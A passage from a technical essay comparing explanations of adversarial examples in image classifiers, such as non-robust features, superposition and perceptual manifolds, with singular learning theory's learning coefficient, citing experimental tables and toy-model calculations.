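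The test used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and four attacks. The table gives the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen unaltered one, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Attack | AUROC |
|---|---|
| PGD | 0.982 |
| AutoAttack | 0.972 |
| Square (random search without gradients) | 0.888 |
| Fast gradient sign method | 0.880 |

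In a test on another CIFAR-10 network, images attacked with PGD formed groups separate from the unaltered images within each predicted class. Walker had expected detection to be difficult because an attacked image lies so close to the original. These results suggest that two nearly identical images can depend on the weights in very different ways, as (1, 0) and (1, 0.5) do when δ is small.

The numbers in the table come from an easier task than checking images one at a time. Keenan and colleagues gave the method all the test images at once and used the correlations among them to build a map that places images with similar responses close together. Each image's score was its average distance to the ten nearest trusted images on that map. The presence of other attacked images may therefore have made each one easier to detect, which would not happen if an attacker sent only one. Keenan and colleagues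 also give no results for competing detectors on these attacks, although Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes had already used classical influence functions to detect adversarial images in 2020.

The result also may not depend much on singular learning theory. Keenan and colleagues reused the settings from their main experiments, with nβ = 100 and γ = 10,000. At these values, the loss restricts the samples as much as the Gaussian term does only in directions where its curvature reaches 100. In flatter directions, the samples come from almost the same Gaussian regardless of the loss. If most directions are this flat, the correlation between two losses is roughly the cosine of the angle between their gradients with respect to the weights. A detector that compared those gradients directly might work about as well.

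Keenan and colleagues explain their method by arguing that abnormal inputs depend on directions in parameter space that are flat for normal data. The regression fits this explanation because, when δ is small, the loss on normal data is almost flat along w₂, and w₂ produces nearly all of the loss variance at the attacked input. However, they checked the explanation in a small network with a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger that they had deliberately trained into it. They argue that such a response has to avoid the steep directions because it would otherwise damage normal performance. Nobody deliberately trains adversarial examples into a network, so this argument does not automatically apply to them.

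The four attacks were designed to fool the classifier but not the detector. An attacker who knew about the detector could look for a perturbation that changes the label while keeping the image's loss correlated with the losses of trusted images. Keenan and colleagues did not test this kind of attack, and the detector may catch far fewer of them than the reported detection rates suggest.

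## Other explanations of adversarial examples, set beside the theory

Most explanations of adversarial examples start from the data, the input space or a network's internal representations. They may still overlap with singular learning theory, because λ also depends on the data and the architecture.

### Patterns that predict well but break easily

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that photographs contain faint patterns that people cannot see but that help predict the label. For two classes with labels y = 1 and y = −1, they call a function f(x) of the image x a useful feature if the average of y·f(x) is positive. The feature is robust if the average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every image. Ordinary training rewards useful features whether or not they are robust, so an attacker can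 exploit the non-robust ones.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues changed each training image slightly so that a standard network assigned it to another class, then labelled the image with that class. The new labels look wrong to a person. The researchers trained new networks on these images and labels, then tested the networks on unaltered images with the correct labels.

| How they chose the new label | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
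|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| At random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| By a fixed rule from the true class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Gabriel Goh found that visible features could account for a small part of the accuracy with random labels. When the labels follow the fixed rule, visible features point to the wrong class, so they should reduce accuracy. The 43.7% accuracy under this rule is therefore stronger evidence, as guessing would give only 10%.

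Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether fragile features are useful outside supervised classification. They built one set of images from the features of a standard classifier and another from those of an adversarially trained one. They then trained networks on each set by four methods, three of which use no labels, and fitted a linear classifier to what the networks had learned. On CIFAR-10, the robust features kept at least 79% of the accuracy that natural images gave with every method, while the fragile features kept only 31% with the worst method. On Tiny ImageNet, the figures were 67% and 13%.

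How useful these patterns are therefore depends on the training method as well as the data. But Li and colleagues, who call the patterns shortcuts, extracted them from supervised classifiers, so models trained with other methods might still rely on fragile patterns of their own.

This account is compatible with singular learning theory. Suppose x₂ in the earlier regression is no longer irrelevant:

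y = x₁ + (0.3/δ)·x₂ + Gaussian noise of variance 1

where x₂ again has standard deviation δ. Leaving x₂ out raises the loss by 0.045 per example, and including it raises λ by 1/2. The free energy therefore favours including x₂ after about 40 examples, whatever δ is. If an attacker then moves x₂ by 0.5, the prediction shifts by 0.15 at δ = 1 and by 15 at δ = 0.01, but λ is 1 in both cases.

In the original regression, the attacker exploited a chance error that shrinks with more data, whereas here more data only confirms the pattern. The theory can explain why a learner adopts a fragile pattern, but λ does not measure how fragile the pattern is.

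Ilyas and colleagues also analyse two Gaussian classes with opposite means and the same covariance matrix. For a fixed total variance, the fitted model is least vulnerable when the inputs vary equally in every direction. With two inputs, the model has five parameters. Because it is regular, λ = 5/2 for every covariance matrix, however vulnerable the fitted model is.

### Interference between features in superposition

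When a network stores features in superposition, as in the toy model with the polygons, their directions overlap. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, with each direction of length 1, reading off feature j gives

aⱼ + sum over i ≠ j of aᵢ·(vᵢ · vⱼ)

Interference is the sum of the effects that other features have on a target feature they overlap with. It usually stays small because few features are active at once, but an attacker can change many features slightly so that their effects add up. If 100 other features each overlap with the target by 0.1, changing each by 0.05 shifts the target by 0.5.

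*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which introduced that toy model, reported that the model became more vulnerable as it stored more features per dimension, but drew no firm conclusion about real networks. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) used a version with 100 features and 20 hidden units. They trained 30 copies and varied how often each feature was active, from always to 10% of the time. Rarer features led to more superposition and generally to greater vulnerability, though vulnerability dipped where the model stored features in opposite pairs.

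They then tested the reverse effect, that of robustness on superposition. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension, and the average interference in the non-robust models was about twice that in the robust ones. Some robust models resisted attacks better than their amount of superposition would suggest, so the arrangement of the features probably matters too.

For real networks, Gorton and Lewis had only indirect evidence. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of ResNet-18 image classifiers, to reconstruct those activations from a few features at a time. The reconstructions were better for more robust classifiers. Less superposition could explain this, but so could activations that vary in fewer directions.

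Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied classifiers instead. In their synthetic task, each input number is evidence for one of k classes, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence. The network compresses the input to m numbers with a matrix W_e and then computes a score for each class c with a weight vector w_c. The perturbation of a given Euclidean length that most raises the score of class t relative to class s is proportional to

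W_eᵀ(w_t − w_s)

The perturbations that PGD found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this direction. That is weak evidence for superposition, because the formula is the gradient of a linear function and would hold without any interference. A control experiment gives stronger evidence. The network could keep the classes orthogonal when it had as many hidden dimensions as classes, and 1,000 attempts then produced no adversarial example that left the correct class unchanged.

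For photographs, Stevinson and colleagues put a narrow layer of width m before the output of a vision transformer. They compared the overlaps between class vectors with how much each attack changed the scores of classes other than the original and the target. The results for CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to 2/255, were:

| Width m | Average overlap | Correlation with attack pattern | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
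|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The correlation also fell with width on CIFAR-100, STL-10 and Tiny ImageNet. Overlap in the last layer therefore helps to predict which other classes an attack affects. But the attacks worked just as well when there was little overlap, reducing the number of correctly classified images by 80% at width 2 and by 85% at width 10. Earlier layers may still contain superposition, and Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not necessary.

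### Interference and λ in the same toy model

Superposition is the account that would be easiest to connect to λ, because Chen and colleagues calculated exact coefficients for the polygon solutions of a small toy model. Their interference is also easy to calculate. Suppose an attacker leaves one feature alone and changes the others by a total Euclidean length s. The correct output for that feature stays the same, but if the output is above zero, it can shift by up to

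s · ‖w‖² · √(k/2 − 1)

where k is the number of arrows in the polygon and ‖w‖ is their length. Minimising the loss gives ‖w‖² = 1.37 for the pentagon and 1.74 for the hexagon, so the largest shifts are 1.68s and 2.47s.

The hexagon has both a higher λ than the plain pentagon, 8.5 compared with 7, and more interference. But the pentagon with a positive bias also has λ = 8.5, and its five arrows are the same as the plain pentagon's, so its shift is 1.68s. The plain pentagon's extra degeneracy allows its sixth arrow to be short instead of zero, which raises the shift to at most about 1.71s. The two pentagons therefore have nearly equal interference despite their different λ, while the hexagon and the biased pentagon have the same λ but different interference.

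The shift does not show which polygon is more robust overall. The hexagon's biases are more negative than the pentagon's (−0.62 compared with −0.28), so an output that is off is harder to switch on. When all the inputs are zero, switching one on takes a perturbation of length 0.25 in the hexagon and 0.17 in the pentagon.

In other models, λ can fall as interference rises. For example, a linear classifier with 30 inputs and 30 classes has a 30×30 weight matrix with 900 free directions. A bottleneck of width 10 limits the matrix to rank 10, which leaves 500. Here λ is roughly half the number of free directions, so the bottleneck lowers it from about 450 to 250 while forcing the classes to overlap. Any relationship between λ and superposition therefore depends on whether superposition comes from adding features or from shrinking the space that holds them.

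Nobody appears to have measured λ, interference and robustness in the same networks. Chen and colleagues' posterior samples would be a good place to start, because the largest shift should jump when the posterior moves from the pentagon to the hexagon. But the loss changes at the same point, so a jump alone would not show that λ matters. To show that, λ would have to help predict worst-case error among solutions with similar loss, even after accounting for interference. The two pentagons suggest that λ would add little to that prediction.

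### The set of inputs a network assigns to a class

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* looks at all the inputs to which a network gives a particular label with more than 90% confidence. It calls this set the network's perceptual manifold for the class. To sample it, the researchers start from random noise and repeatedly change the pixels to raise the probability of the class, stopping when it passes 90%. They then calculate the variance vᵢ of the samples along each principal direction, and from these the participation ratio

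(v₁ + v₂ + …)² / (v₁² + v₂² + …)

This equals the number of dimensions if all the variances are equal, and 1 if all the variation is in one direction.

For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. A second measure, based on the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had lower dimensions, but the most robust still had a participation ratio of about 250. Some samples from its lowest-dimensional classes, with ratios between 80 and 140, looked like horses, dogs or deer, while samples from high-dimensional classes looked like noise.

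The proposed mechanism is that a set with nearly as many dimensions as the input space passes close to every image, so a small change can move the image into it. In a simulation with random ellipsoids, the average squared distance from a random point to an ellipsoid fell from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid's dimension rose. But a standard attack of 8/255 per pixel can cover a squared distance of only 3, so the simulation supports the predicted trend but does not show that adversarial examples must exist.

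The sampling method also accounts for part of the correlation with robustness. Pure noise has a participation ratio of 3,072. If a network is easy to fool, a tiny change to a noise image pushes it past 90% confidence, so the samples are still almost pure noise. A robust network requires larger changes, which leave less of the noise. The measured dimension therefore partly reflects how much the search had to change the images. For any continuous network, the set of inputs that pass the threshold has 3,072 dimensions as long as it includes one in the interior of the pixel range, because all sufficiently close inputs also pass.

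This account and singular learning theory both concern volume, but λ describes a set of parameters, while the perceptual manifold is a set of inputs. Noise images do not affect the population loss on photographs, so the two accounts neither compete nor support each other. One could include noise images in the theory by adding them to the data with the label "none of these", but this would change the loss and possibly λ.

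### Compact classes in the hidden layers

Ren, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, attribute vulnerability to the way ordinary training arranges images in the hidden layers. If images of one class are widely scattered and close to other classes, a small change can move an image across a boundary. They therefore train one layer at a time, with the loss

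| d_between/d_within − α | + β · (classification loss)

where d_between and d_within measure the squared distances between images of different classes and of the same class. The target ratio α is slightly above 1, and β sets the weight of the classification loss.

They tested networks with three hidden layers of 1,000 tanh units on MNIST and a greyscale version of CIFAR-10. Accuracy on unaltered images was similar to that of ordinarily trained networks, and it fell more slowly under the fast gradient sign method and random noise. These are weak tests. A saturated tanh unit has a very small gradient, so a one-step attack can miss perturbations that a longer search would find. Even if controlling distances does improve robustness, that would not prove that poorly arranged classes make ordinary networks vulnerable.

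This account is mathematically the closest to Watanabe's. To analyse a network with one hidden layer, Ren and colleagues define a posterior over its weights, with density proportional to

exp( −(c/2)·‖W‖² − loss/T )

where c and T are positive constants and the loss uses squared penalties instead of the absolute value. They integrate out the weights, which leaves a distribution over the hidden activations. Minus the logarithm of the full integral is a free energy, so one could define a volume exponent for this loss too. But the error formula λ/n would not follow, for the same reason as with the robust loss. Their calculation also concerns a finite dataset, not the large-n limit in which λ appears.

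### Which perturbations work, and on which networks

An attacker needs a direction, which a single number such as λ cannot specify. Stevinson and colleagues describe two models, each with three classes in two dimensions. Classes 1 and 2 have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) in both models, but the third vector is (1, 1)/√2 in the first and (1, −1)/√2 in the second. The best attack from class 1 to class 2 does not change the third input in the first model, but changes it more than either of the other two in the second. If these were linear regression networks that matched their targets exactly, Aoyagi's formula would give λ = 4 for both.

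For linear classifiers, Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, derive exactly when an attack exists that leaves the true classifier's score unchanged. Let ŵ be the fitted weights and ŵ⊥ the part of ŵ perpendicular to the true weights. An attack of Euclidean length at most ε can reach the decision boundary from x if and only if

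ε · ‖ŵ⊥‖ ≥ |ŵ · x|

The shortest such attack is along ŵ⊥. If each input has 784 independent Gaussian components with equal variances, and the cosine between the fitted and true weights is 0.99, the two classifiers disagree on only 4.5% of inputs, but such an attack a tenth as long as a typical input can change the fitted classifier's answer on 31%. Even where λ predicts the typical size of an error like ŵ⊥, it does not predict the error's direction.

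The fragile predictive patterns that Ilyas and colleagues describe would not count as a weakness under this definition, because changing one also changes the true score. People call the changed image adversarial because they would still give it its original label.

These accounts also make predictions about transfer, where an attack made for one network fools another. If fragile patterns are responsible, attacks should transfer between networks that learn the same patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on images that had been perturbed and relabelled using a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50.

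If superposition is responsible, transfer should depend on how similarly the networks arrange their features. Stevinson and colleagues varied the correlations between inputs in the synthetic task and trained networks from different random starting points.

| Correlations in the data | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Between pairs of classes | 33% |
| Across all classes in a cycle | 98% |

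Stronger correlations led different networks to similar arrangements. Stevinson and colleagues also prove that networks whose arrangements differ only by a rotation have the same best attacks. This is true with or without superposition, because rotating both weight matrices leaves the function unchanged. The experiment shows that attacks can also transfer between networks that are similar but not identical.

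λ makes no comparable prediction, because two networks can have the same coefficient and compute different functions. Nor does the theory imply that two learners that agree on the data will agree on an attacker's inputs. The training method matters too, since Li and colleagues found that attacks transferred poorly between networks trained by supervised classification and those trained without labels.
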